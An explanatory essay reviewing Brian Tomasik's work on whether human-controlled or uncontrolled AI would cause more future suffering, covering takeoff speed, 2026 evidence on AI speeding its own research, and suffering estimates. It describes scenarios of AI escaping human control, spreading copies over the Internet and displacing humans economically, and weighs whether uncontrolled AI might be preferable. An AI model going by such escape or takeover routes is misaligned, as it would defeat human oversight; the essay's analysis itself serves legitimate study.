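# Brian Tomasik's "Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering"

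## What is the essay, and what question does it try to answer?

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) is a long essay by the American writer Brian Tomasik on what advanced AI could mean for people who care above all about preventing suffering. Tomasik asks whether, given that priority, it is better for humans to stay in control of the machines they build. Many writers on the dangers of AI take for granted that humans should stay in control, and ask how they might do so.

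Philosophers call moral views of this kind "suffering-focused ethics" because they give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Someone with such a view who could either spare one person a month of agony or bring several contented new people into existence would spare the one person. Tomasik calls people who act mainly on that priority "suffering reducers". He wrote that he had found no detailed analysis of how they should think about advanced AI, and he considered this a serious gap.

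The essay leaves open whether human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Near the end, Tomasik scores possible projects out of ten for their value to suffering reducers, and he gives research on this question a ten. Magnus Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik has since put the probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering at 52 percent, and adds that the wider debate has produced no clear consensus.

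### The author and the text

According to his personal website, Tomasik earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009 and then worked at Microsoft for four years, improving Bing's search results. He publishes mainly on another site, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, which he started in 2006 under a different name. It has more than 130 pieces, many of them about wild animals. In 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on how to reduce suffering in the long-run future. The institute, which has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk since March 2020, published the essay.

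Both parts of this career influenced the essay. Tomasik argues like a working programmer, from how long software takes to build and how often it breaks, and he is impatient with theories that ignore how much computation is needed. He also had a stake in some of the conclusions. The charities he suggests to donors include his own institute, whose entire 2015 budget he raised himself, according to his résumé. He is open about the connection between the institute and his values, but it is still relevant when he gives top marks to work that, he says, no other organisation was doing.

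The essay is dated from 14 May 2014 to 3 January 2019, and in that time it grew to more than 200,000 characters, about the length of a short book. Its parts date from different years. Tomasik wrote the oldest before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the risks of AI to a general audience later in 2014. In a February 2015 note, Tomasik says he is surprised that the publicity came "far sooner than I imagined it would". He must have added his point-by-point reply to Bostrom's book after the first version. He dates his assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that takes a mathematical approach to AI safety, to late 2014 and early 2015, and warns that some of it is out of date. In a November 2015 note, he moves further toward expecting slow progress. In the part on game-playing programs, he discusses matches from 2016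 and cites articles from 2017.

Tomasik dated only some of these layers, so "now" can refer to times years apart in neighboring paragraphs. For instance, he writes in an undated passage that the leaders in AI "right now" seem to be mostly in academia, which was defensible in 2014 but odd by 2019. It therefore helps to know when he made a claim before crediting or faulting him for it.

The summary exists in two versions, both dated May 2014. In the longer one, Tomasik writes that AI "will transform the world later this century", expects the change to be gradual, and calls the danger "rogue AI". In the shorter one, which the bibliographic entry for Tomasik (2014) reproduces, he writes that AI "will likely transform" the world, and the open question concerns "uncontrolled or controlled AIs". The shorter version omits the forecast of gradual change, so someone who knows only that version would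 not learn that the essay takes a position on how AI will arrive.

### From "a bunch of hacks" to AGI

Tomasik was sceptical of the subject at first. In 2005 a friend pointed him to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he assumed that Kurzweil was crazy. A year later he discovered Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He took its ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's but was still embarrassed to mention the institute to other people.

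Studying the field at first made Tomasik more doubtful. He switched his major to computer science in 2007 and read the textbooks on machine learning, which seemed to him to be statistics under a different name. Neural networks looked like an elaborate form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. "AI programs are just a bunch of hacks," he thought. He saw nothing in them that resembled the intelligence people meant when they talked about thinking machines.

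Cognitive science changed Tomasik's mind by showing him that the brain, too, seemed to consist of separate modules running particular algorithms, many of which looked as "dumb" as the programs he had dismissed. He granted that animal brains combine these parts in very complex and robust ways. But if human intelligence arises from unintelligent parts, finding such parts in a computer is no evidence that intelligence could never arise there. He concluded that narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task, differs from a brain in degree and not in kind, and that broad AI might come from combining a lot of narrow AI in the right way.

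This is a good argument against one reason for thinking human-level AI impossible, but a weak guide to anything else. It doesn't show how many pieces are missing or how hard they are to stitch together, and a difference of degree can be enormous, as Tomasik's own example shows. Bacteria on a suitable planet might eventually "develop calculus", by first evolving into animals that can do mathematics. In the later passages on games, he treats the stitching as the hard part, on which researchers had made the least progress. So he could change his mind about what was possible and still expect a long wait, as he did.

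### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the broad range of mental tasks that people can do. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* defines it more strictly, as a machine that performs any cognitive task at least as well as any human. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, fell far short of both standards because it could only play chess. A system that could learn bookkeeping, plan a journey and write a decent letter would be much closer. Tomasik thinks the line between AI and AGI is blurred, with machines of every degree of generality in between.

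Tomasik uses "controlled AI" to mean advanced AI that some group of humans successfully directs. For example, a government would have controlled AI if it used such a system to run its hospitals and the system ran them as the government intended. Uncontrolled AI pursues goals that no human group directs. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would take apart cities and eventually planets for material. Tomasik thinks this example is almost certainly too simple, because a real system might not be a unified agent with one clear goal, but he uses it until someone works out more realistic cases.

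Whether humans keep control of AI is a separate question from how quickly it advances. In a hard takeoff, one project pulls rapidly ahead of the rest. For example, a single laboratory's program might redesign itself over a few weeks until no company or army could match it. In a soft takeoff, AI advances gradually across many developers and the wider economy, much as the Internet did. Tomasik thought a soft takeoff more likely but did not find it reassuring, because he expected many uncontrolled AIs to gain power slowly, first as trading partners of humans and then as competitors that put humans out of business.

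A suffering subroutine is a process inside a larger computer system that might itself suffer. Suppose an AI builds factories using moderately intelligent robots, and each robot runs a routine that detects damage and makes the robot try to escape it. If that routine works roughly as pain does in an animal, Tomasik thinks it plausible that part of the robot feels something like stress or fear. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. A galaxy full of such robots would be an example. The term "s-risk" is newer than the essay's first version. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* traces it to a September 2016 paper and a June 2017 talk, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) formally defines it.

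Later writers at the institute also sorted s-risks by their causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates suffering that is a by-product of some large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises in nature without anyone causing it. The factory robots' suffering is a by-product, as is most of what worries Tomasik in the essay, although he also acknowledges that sadists could use large computers to cause suffering.

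### Why "controlled" and not "friendly" or "aligned"

Tomasik explains his choice of words in a footnote, and the choice matters throughout the essay. Around 2014, many people who worried about AI spoke of "friendly AI". He asks whether this means friendly to the survival and flourishing of humanity or to the reduction of suffering. If it means "friendly to your values", then friendly AI is good for you by definition, and the term's meaning changes with each speaker. He finds "aligned", now the usual word, somewhat less loaded, but thinks it still suggests that someone is aiming the machine at a morally correct target.

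"Controlled" leaves open who is in charge and what they want. Tomasik likes the word because it covers "AIs controlled by evil humans". The research that would let a humane government direct a powerful AI would also let a cruel one direct it, so its success makes both outcomes more likely. Calling AI "friendly" more or less assumes that it would be good, while "controlled" allows for the possibility that it would be bad.

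"Controlled AI" covers AI directed by very different rulers, so a verdict on it is an average over them. A suffering reducer might welcome some of these rulers and dread others. Tomasik also uses his terms inconsistently. When he estimates the suffering in each kind of future, he writes of "human-inspired" and "rogue" AI, but "human-inspired" describes where an AI's goals come from, not who directs it. An AI could absorb something close to human values and then escape human control. This case fits neither label well, and Tomasik treats it separately as one of the worst possibilities.

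### What the argument needs

The essay assumes that reducing suffering should take priority, that a wide range of systems can suffer, and that colonizing space would multiply suffering. Readers may reject any of these premises.

Tomasik states the priority on suffering as his own value and does not argue for it at length. Many people would reject it because they also care about happiness, or about there being people at all. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, compares several positions, including "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, and "further-loss views", which add the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. On a further-loss view, an AI that kills everyone causes an enormous loss that Tomasik's estimates leave out. Someone with this view can accept all of his estimates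 and still prefer human control, especially since Tomasik finds the comparison of suffering so close. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* argues that virtually every plausible moral theory regards suffering as deeply important, whatever else it values, so the estimates are still useful to such a reader, though hardly decisive.

Tomasik takes AGI seriously partly because he thinks brains and computers differ only in degree, and the same thought led to his generous view of which systems can suffer. He sees no good place to draw a line between systems that deserve moral concern and those that don't. He thinks human-level robots would deserve human-level treatment even if their algorithms were quite unlike ours, and that present-day computers already deserve "a tiny bit of moral concern". A critic has a stronger case here, because showing that machines can be intelligent doesn't show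 that they can feel. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, as a practised driver does on a familiar road, and he is partly sympathetic. *The standard case for delaying AI* also mentions, as a position someone could coherently hold, that the AIs we create will lack a morally valuable kind of consciousness.

Tomasik argues that an AI that wiped out all life would not end all suffering, as people commonly assume, because it would fill the world with digital creatures, some of which could suffer. This argument fails if digital creatures can't suffer. A person who cared only about suffering would then have reason to prefer the uncontrolled AI, since a future under human control would still contain sick people and hungry animals. A middle position is that a detailed simulation of a person can suffer but a robot's damage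 routine can't. This would rule out some possible sources of suffering in both futures, and the comparison would then depend on how many humanlike minds each kind of AI would run.

The scale of Tomasik's concern comes from his premise about space. He expects almost any advanced AI to spread beyond Earth, if only to build larger computers and learn more, and he would rather it did not happen, because it would probably "astronomically multiply sentience and therefore suffering". One can doubt that an AI would spread, and he admits exceptions himself, such as a system content with a modest goal, or colonization proving infeasible. More minds also might not mean more suffering, because the share of them that suffer could shrink as fast as their number grows. A civilization able to settle the galaxy might also be able to design minds without agony. But even a tiny share of an astronomical number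 is a great many. People who value happiness can accept the whole premise and still welcome colonization for the happy lives it would bring.

If AI stays on Earth, the choice between controlled and uncontrolled AI still matters, but on the scale of one planet. Tomasik's priorities would also have to change. He much prefers work on AGI safety to work on engineered diseases or destructive nanotechnology, because those could kill everyone without sending anything into space, and he considers such an outcome far less important to prevent. Few people who value human survival for its own sake would rank the dangers in that order.

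## How did Tomasik expect advanced AI to arrive, and how have the forecasts held up?

For years Tomasik leaned toward Yudkowsky's view that one machine would suddenly surpass everyone else. He respected Yudkowsky's opinions and, by his own account, "didn't ponder the details too closely". In early 2014 a friend objected that a human-level mind needs enormous computing power, so AI would advance slowly and spread through society before any one team could pull far ahead. This persuaded Tomasik. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk he defends this gradual scenario, called a soft takeoff, at length, mostly with arguments about how engineering works.

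### Why he expected gradual progress

Tomasik knew of no single advance in AI that was astronomically better than what came before. He thought the best new ideas in machine learning might cut error rates in half, which can be worth a lot of money but is far less than a hard takeoff requires. He quotes Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research for nine years and never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference over other reasonable ones.

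In Tomasik's experience, data mattered more than algorithms. Google search is so good, he writes, largely because it has so many users that even obscure queries and misspellings turn up in its logs. But a system needs hardware to process the data, and hardware improves at a fairly steady rate. Even a perfect algorithm would be limited by hardware. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has designed a theoretically optimal general agent, AIXItl, but most AI researchers think it useless in practice because it would need an astronomical amount of computation.

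Tomasik was especially convinced by the writer J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a world power on its own would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and machinery. It would do better to specialize, sell its services and buy whatever else it needed. Tomasik adds that ambitious people usually go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley rather than plot world domination on their own.

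Hall's argument works well against a machine that improves itself in isolation, but less well against one that takes what others have made, because that machine doesn't have to produce more than they do. Tomasik recognized this. He thought an AI no smarter than a human might take control of human infrastructure by spreading copies of itself over the Internet, and he found this more plausible than rapid self-improvement.

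### The growth equations

Many people expect an explosion once AI can improve itself. Tomasik puts their reasoning into two equations, in which I(t) is the intelligence of AI at time t. While humans build the machines with a constant level of skill c, intelligence grows in a straight line:

dI/dt = c, so I(t) = I(0) + ct

Once AIs design their own successors, the rate of improvement rises with their intelligence, and growth is exponential:

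dI/dt = kI, so I(t) = I(0)e^(kt)

(Tomasik leaves k out of the exponent, which is unfortunate because one of his best objections is about the size of k.)

The exponential eventually overtakes the straight line, but that may take a long time. Suppose, as an illustration that isn't Tomasik's, that I is 1 today and human engineers add one unit a year. If k is 0.5, the exponential overtakes the line after about 2.5 years. If k is 0.02, roughly the growth rate of a rich country's economy, it takes about 280 years.

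One reason Tomasik gives for expecting a small k is that it is usually easier to improve something far dumber than you are than something as smart as you are. Similarly, a company can catch up with the market leader by copying its designs. Much smarter humans were improving the AIs of his day, but a human-level AI would have no better model to copy.

However, the two equations make self-improvement look slower than it would be, because they assume that humans stop work when machines start. If both contribute, then dI/dt = c + kI, and growth is faster from the beginning than the straight line for humans alone. Even with k at 0.02, intelligence would reach about 53 after 35 years, compared with 36 for humans alone. This combined equation also better fits Tomasik's description of software tools raising human ability from 1 to 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3, with no sudden jump when a machine reaches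 the human level.

He also doubts that progress would stay proportional to intelligence. Computers made engineers much more capable, as Hanson points out, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up, because the design problems got harder too. The theory does not establish how progress depends on intelligence. Growth would be quadratic, with no explosion, if progress rose only with the square root of intelligence, while intelligence in the equation would reach infinity in a finite time if progress rose with the square.

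Tomasik also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. For example, if half of a research project's time goes to waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed.

### The replies to Bostrom

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that AI might be only one key insight away from dramatic progress. Tomasik replies that there is little precedent for this. Neural networks came in stages over decades, and the Internet was built up from many ideas. He thinks nuclear weapons come closest to a single decisive step, but may be an outlier. Bostrom also suggests that people might not notice a system's progress until it crossed some threshold. Tomasik calls this absurd, because the developers would "live and breathe performance numbers". Developers still follow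 these numbers closely, but the numbers have become less dependable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Yudkowsky had a good counterexample in DeepMind's Atari player, a single program that learned dozens of video games without a specialized program for each. Tomasik granted that a general tool can make many specialized ones obsolete at once, but thought it happened here because the games are so simple. The same program scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* until researchers added a form of "curiosity", which he took as another case of progress by small tweaks. Yudkowsky's view has held up better on this point, since developers now train one model to write code, solve science problems and hold a conversation.

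Bostrom also suggests that an AI might cross a threshold in reading ability and suddenly absorb the whole Internet. Tomasik replies that reading with understanding develops gradually. Before a machine could read like a ten-year-old, he argues, another would have read like a six-year-old, and some company would already have had it read the Internet for a small commercial advantage. This is a strong reply, and events have largely supported it. Developers have trained successive generations of language models on huge amounts of text, and the models' abilities have grown over years.

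Tomasik compares AI self-improvement to the world economy and Moore's law, which also build on their own growth but have not exploded. He asks why an AI should improve itself any faster than humanity already does, at least in "subjective time", or time as the machine experiences it.

Tomasik concedes that speed and copying are perhaps the best arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to humans. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and with enough hardware it could also copy itself many times. He answers that the world would have more than 10,000 AI developers by then, that slightly weaker AIs would help humans keep up, and that any rich group near the frontier could use the same advantages. He also cites Hanson's view that faster minds would cause a single jump in output and might not raise the growth rate permanently, but he admits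 that such a jump could still radically change the balance of power between humans and machines. At 10,000 times human speed, a thousand subjective years pass in about five weeks. Progress would be slower if the machine had to wait for experiments or new chips, so the case for a soft takeoff depends heavily on such delays.

Tomasik links to a video in which Søren Elverlin replies to this part of the essay, and says he agrees with some of Elverlin's points and disagrees with others.

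### How humans could lose control slowly

Tomasik compares AI to the world economy to explain how a soft takeoff can still end badly. The economy is more capable than any single person. It improves itself, because better tools and knowledge help people make even better ones. It also tends roughly toward maximum output, though nobody chose this as humanity's goal, and Tomasik therefore calls it a kind of paperclip maximizer. He expects that AIs that outcompeted humans in business would then gain political influence and soon control the world.

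Tomasik describes the United States after the Second World War as a mild case of such a takeover. The country used its resources to become better at producing resources, and gained enormous influence without killing everyone else. He thinks AIs with very different values, or with no need to trade, might treat humans more the way European settlers treated Native Americans.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to calling corporations superintelligent, arguing that no number of chimpanzees, however well organized, will learn to write. Tomasik replied that no single neuron can write either, and that companies also evolve, since the better-organized ones last longer and others copy them. He conceded that companies gain far less from organization than neurons do.

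The analogy requires only a process that many people take part in and nobody can stop. Economic competition is plausibly such a process, even if corporations aren't superintelligent. One important weakness of the analogy is that it may understate the danger. People have some power over today's economy because it still depends on them as workers and customers, but an economy of machines might not.

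### The forecasts about timing

Tomasik put the chance of at least human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75 percent, assuming no major disaster. Elsewhere he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AGI within 50 years, and that his median estimate "might be like ~90 years from now". He did not date that passage, but if he wrote it between 2014 and 2019, the 50 years end between 2064 and 2069, and the median falls between 2104 and 2109.

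Evidence from 2026 makes these forecasts look much too slow, although they haven't strictly failed because the dates are still far off. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

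The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and results on those tasks may poorly predict results on messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, even by the low figures, AI is already speeding up its own development, decades before Tomasik expected human-level machines.

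The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear, and a trend this short is a weak basis for any date. But Tomasik's forecast would be badly off even if AGI took another ten years. Tomasik warned that long estimates like his could easily be wrong by a factor of two and might be wrong by a factor of four. A quarter of 90 years is about 22, so AGI before the late 2030s would probably fall outside even this margin.

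Tomasik assumed as a rule that a technology would take longer than the media suggested, because people tend to underestimate how long projects will take and the press prefers bold predictions. The rule was sensible and would have worked well for much of the history of AI, but it gave him no way to notice when progress had sped up.

In November 2015 Tomasik predicted that people would have vastly more powerful software tools "long before" highly competent autonomous agents, because common-sense behavior is much harder to program than a tool for one domain. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, digital assistants match human ones at most tasks in 2065. Chatbots did come before capable agents, but only by a few years. Anthropic reports that METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model at "at least" 16 hours on a test of long tasks, near the limit of what the test could measure. On another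 test, which required rerunning the analysis behind published papers and confirming the results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later.

Tomasik also doubted that companies would have much incentive to build highly autonomous AI, and thought universities or governments might be better suited to it. Companies have built it anyway, partly because an agent that can write code is useful to the company that makes it.

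Tomasik did not think that researchers could get past the problems of planning and common sense just by scaling up deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network tries actions and receives rewards for good results. In a footnote, he imagines a program that learns to be funny by printing one letter at a time and waiting for a human judge to laugh. It would print garbage more or less forever. Researchers could first give it a simple language model so that most of its output made sense, but he thought this would turn a general problem into a narrow one, because people would have built in so much knowledge beforehand.

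Developers now build their most general systems in much this way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how a model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then learns through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. So Tomasik was right that reinforcement learning from scratch would not be enough, but he underestimated what it could do after language training. A model can learn a great deal of general knowledge from text without anyone specifying it by hand.

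The second stage has added a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Tomasik considered reinforcement learning the existing method closest to AGI, and took its rarity in commercial products as a sign that AGI was many decades away. By that reasoning, its use in leading commercial models should have shortened his timeline considerably.

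### The forecasts about the shape of takeoff

Tomasik's views on how AI would progress have held up better than his dates. He expected improvement in many steps, with AI tools speeding up research well before any machine matched humans at everything. METR's estimate is consistent with this. If the pace at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI contributes about 40 percent of current progress, assuming the contributions simply add up. In the mixed equation, kI would be large but still smaller than the other terms combined.

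Progress has not been smooth, however. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's figures for 13 models it has trained since its 2022 model, GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. On their measure, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A hard takeoff might begin with an acceleration like this.

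The fast decline in loss could also have a more mundane cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the loss should return to a slower decline once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas if AI is driving the improvement, the fast decline could continue or even steepen.

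The leading developer has also changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that now includes comments on METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. According to the same thread, Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. Tomasik's argument would lead one to expect this, since he thought that any rich group near the frontier could use the same advantages.

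nostalgebraist also offers a different explanation for METR's result, which is that Anthropic simply got the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. If this explains most of what happened at Anthropic, AI has contributed less to its own improvement than METR thinks. METR saw private data that might settle the matter, but outsiders can't check the redacted parts.

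Tomasik's expectation that advances would spread through society fits the evidence less well. A few companies lead the field, and they use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information to avoid speeding up other developers. If a company's methods are valuable enough to hide, it could use them to pull far ahead of its rivals, though none has done so yet.

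A July note from METR (2026) provides some evidence on bottlenecks too. It examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. But METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. In one standard economic model, if researchers had spent half their time coding, eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the research. Chollet was right that the other work holds progress back, but it has not stopped progress from accelerating.

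Tomasik expected the step from human-level AI to AI much smarter than all of humanity combined to take at least years, and perhaps decades, because of the hardware it would need. That step has not happened yet, and experts disagree about what to expect. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' report on an expert workshop, says some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign of full automation and very rapid progress, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

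## Would controlled or uncontrolled AI cause more suffering?

The writer Pablo Stafforini holds a view close to the common one that a rogue AI would end suffering by killing everything on Earth. In *My beliefs, updated*, he gives only a 5 percent chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI, because he thinks uncontrolled AGI would probably lead to none. Tomasik puts the chance at 52 percent. His comparison depends on how many of a rogue AI's digital minds would suffer, and how badly.

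### Why a rogue AI might create minds

An AI spreading through space would need adaptable robots, because nobody can fully program a factory in advance for an unfamiliar planet. Tomasik thinks such robots might suffer, and he cites researchers who argue that emotion may be central to intelligence. A robot could perhaps switch off its fear when it had to sacrifice itself, but he thinks it might still be extremely distressed at failing in its mission.

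Sotala and Gloor suggest that such workers might have bad feelings and few good ones. They draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed would have a use for negative emotions but little use for positive ones. This is speculative because it applies a theory of human emotion to machines, and a robot might respond to a warning signal and avoid danger without feeling anything. Sotala and Gloor accept that suffering subroutines would be less common if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

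Tomasik worried more about scientific research. An AI might want to know how life evolves, or how likely it is to meet aliens. He cited Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that for some systems, the only way to find the result is to run the whole process. A detailed enough simulation of an evolving planet would contain creatures that starve or get eaten. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer "mind crime".

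There is a good case that a rogue AI would need far fewer minds than this. Once the paperclip factories were running, they might follow fixed routines, with no hunger or predators, few accidents and little need for intelligent workers. The AI would still need some supervisors, and perhaps a few planets' worth of computers for research and defense, but most of its territory could be simple machinery. Tomasik largely accepts this. The argument also makes human control look worse by comparison, because people want varied experiences, which require minds to have them, whereas a finished paperclip needs no further thought.

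Simulations may also need less detail than Tomasik feared. He doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet exactly, so even an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds exactly, and would have to simplify to simulate more. Ecologists already get reasonable results from models that represent an animal as little more than a number. However, Tomasik expects an AI to keep detail where it matters most, such as in the cells of alien organisms, and those organisms are the part of the simulation that might suffer.

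### The made-up estimates

Tomasik put numbers on these possibilities, which he called "made-up", in arbitrary units. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented. The totals in the last row are sums of his figures.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | -20 | -30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | -80 | -60 |
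| Strange or extreme behavior | -10 | none given |
| Wild-animal suffering that environmentalists preserve | none given | -0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | none given | -3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | -100 |
| Sadism | none given | -15 |
| Expanding the amount of physics that exists | -100 | -70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
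| **Total** | **-210** | **-228.2** |

Human empathy makes little difference in these figures. Tomasik expects it to make experiments less cruel, but also expects human-inspired AI to need more subroutines that can suffer, because human values are more complicated than the goal of making paperclips. The first two rows add up to -100 for uncontrolled AI and -90 for human-inspired AI.

The largest entry found only in the human column is for simulations that people want for their own sake. Tomasik's examples are violent video games with conscious monsters and a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that nobody has thought about. He doesn't expect most such simulations to contain intense suffering, but the entry is large because there might be so many of them.

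"Expanding physics" means finding a way to make the universe larger or longer-lasting, or to fit more computation into it. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but it accounts for almost half the suffering in the uncontrolled column.

Tomasik's figures favor uncontrolled AI by 18.2 units, which doesn't match his later statement that a first-guess calculation "may tip in favor of a human-inspired AI".

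The gap is so small that changing one entry by 20 units reverses the order. If the simulations people value counted for -80, human-inspired AI would total -208.2 and come out slightly ahead. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars", so neither the sums nor his later sentence gives much reason to prefer one future over the other.

The figures are more useful for showing which guesses matter. Without the row on expanding physics, the totals are -110 and -158.2, and uncontrolled AI has a much larger advantage. Without the row on simulations that people value, human-inspired AI improves to -128.2 and does much better than uncontrolled AI. Some errors would affect both columns. If coarse models were good enough for science and cut the suffering from experiments by three-quarters, the totals would be -150 and -183.2. The comparison therefore depends much more on what people would choose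 to simulate for its own sake than on how an AI would do its research.

### Maximizers and minimizers

An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would favor a larger universe, while one trying to eliminate something, such as cancer, would favor a smaller universe with fewer places for cancer to occur. Tomasik assumes that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it, so for a minimizer he changes the physics entry from -100 to +50. This raises the total for uncontrolled AI from -210 to -60, which is much better than either total in the table.

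Tomasik guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers, but he doesn't know by how much. He also thinks a sophisticated AI would probably have both kinds of goals, just as animals have both pleasure and pain. In his figures, even a few minimizers would add to the advantage of uncontrolled AI. If one in ten uncontrolled AIs were a minimizer, the average would be -195. But this improvement comes entirely from the physics entry, so it disappears if nobody can change how much physics exists.

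### Conflict between AIs

None of Tomasik's estimates covers war or threats between AIs, although he notes elsewhere in the essay that a single power in charge of everything would reduce the risk of conflicts that cause "cosmic damage".

Threats could matter a great deal because they give an AI a reason to cause suffering on purpose. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort a rival that cares about suffering. This would not work on a paperclip maximizer, because it wouldn't care. A compassionate AI might therefore attract threats that an indifferent one would not, but it would also be less likely to make them. Adding threats to the table could make either column worse, and the worst case may be a world with both kinds of AI.

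Later researchers have given conflict more attention. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to s-risks lists research on AI designs less prone to destructive conflict, along with research on near misses, among the most robust ways to reduce s-risks.

### Near misses

In the 2014 essay, Tomasik already worried about an AI that got human values almost right. It might try to create huge numbers of happy simulated people but leave out details to save computing power, causing them to develop mental disorders or go mad in their strange surroundings. An AI with random goals would almost never do this, because it would have no reason to create people. He thought successful human control would also lower the risk, since humans should notice the problem and fix it. He didn't give a number for this possibility either.

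Tomasik later wrote at greater length about such near misses, using two imaginary cases. In the first, SignFlip, an AI has instructions to maximize V, a perfect description of human values. Then a cosmic ray flips one sign in its memory, and it maximizes -V instead, filling every galaxy it can reach with whatever humans consider most terrible. A more accurate description of human values makes this outcome worse.

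Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could check one another's work for misplaced minus signs. But small errors sometimes reverse the meaning of a message. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign examined a fraudulent email sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, and replied that it was "legitimate", which did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

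The second case, MisconfiguredMinds, is closer to the scenario in the 2014 essay. Humans ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures suffer from severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik thinks this would produce far less suffering per unit of computation than SignFlip, because the AI would cause it by accident, but the total could still be enormous.

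Wider moral concern could make this case worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Suppose animal advocates had persuaded the designers to value happy cows, and the AI filled space with disturbed ones instead. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human would consider this worse than the same mistake with people.

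### The risk curve

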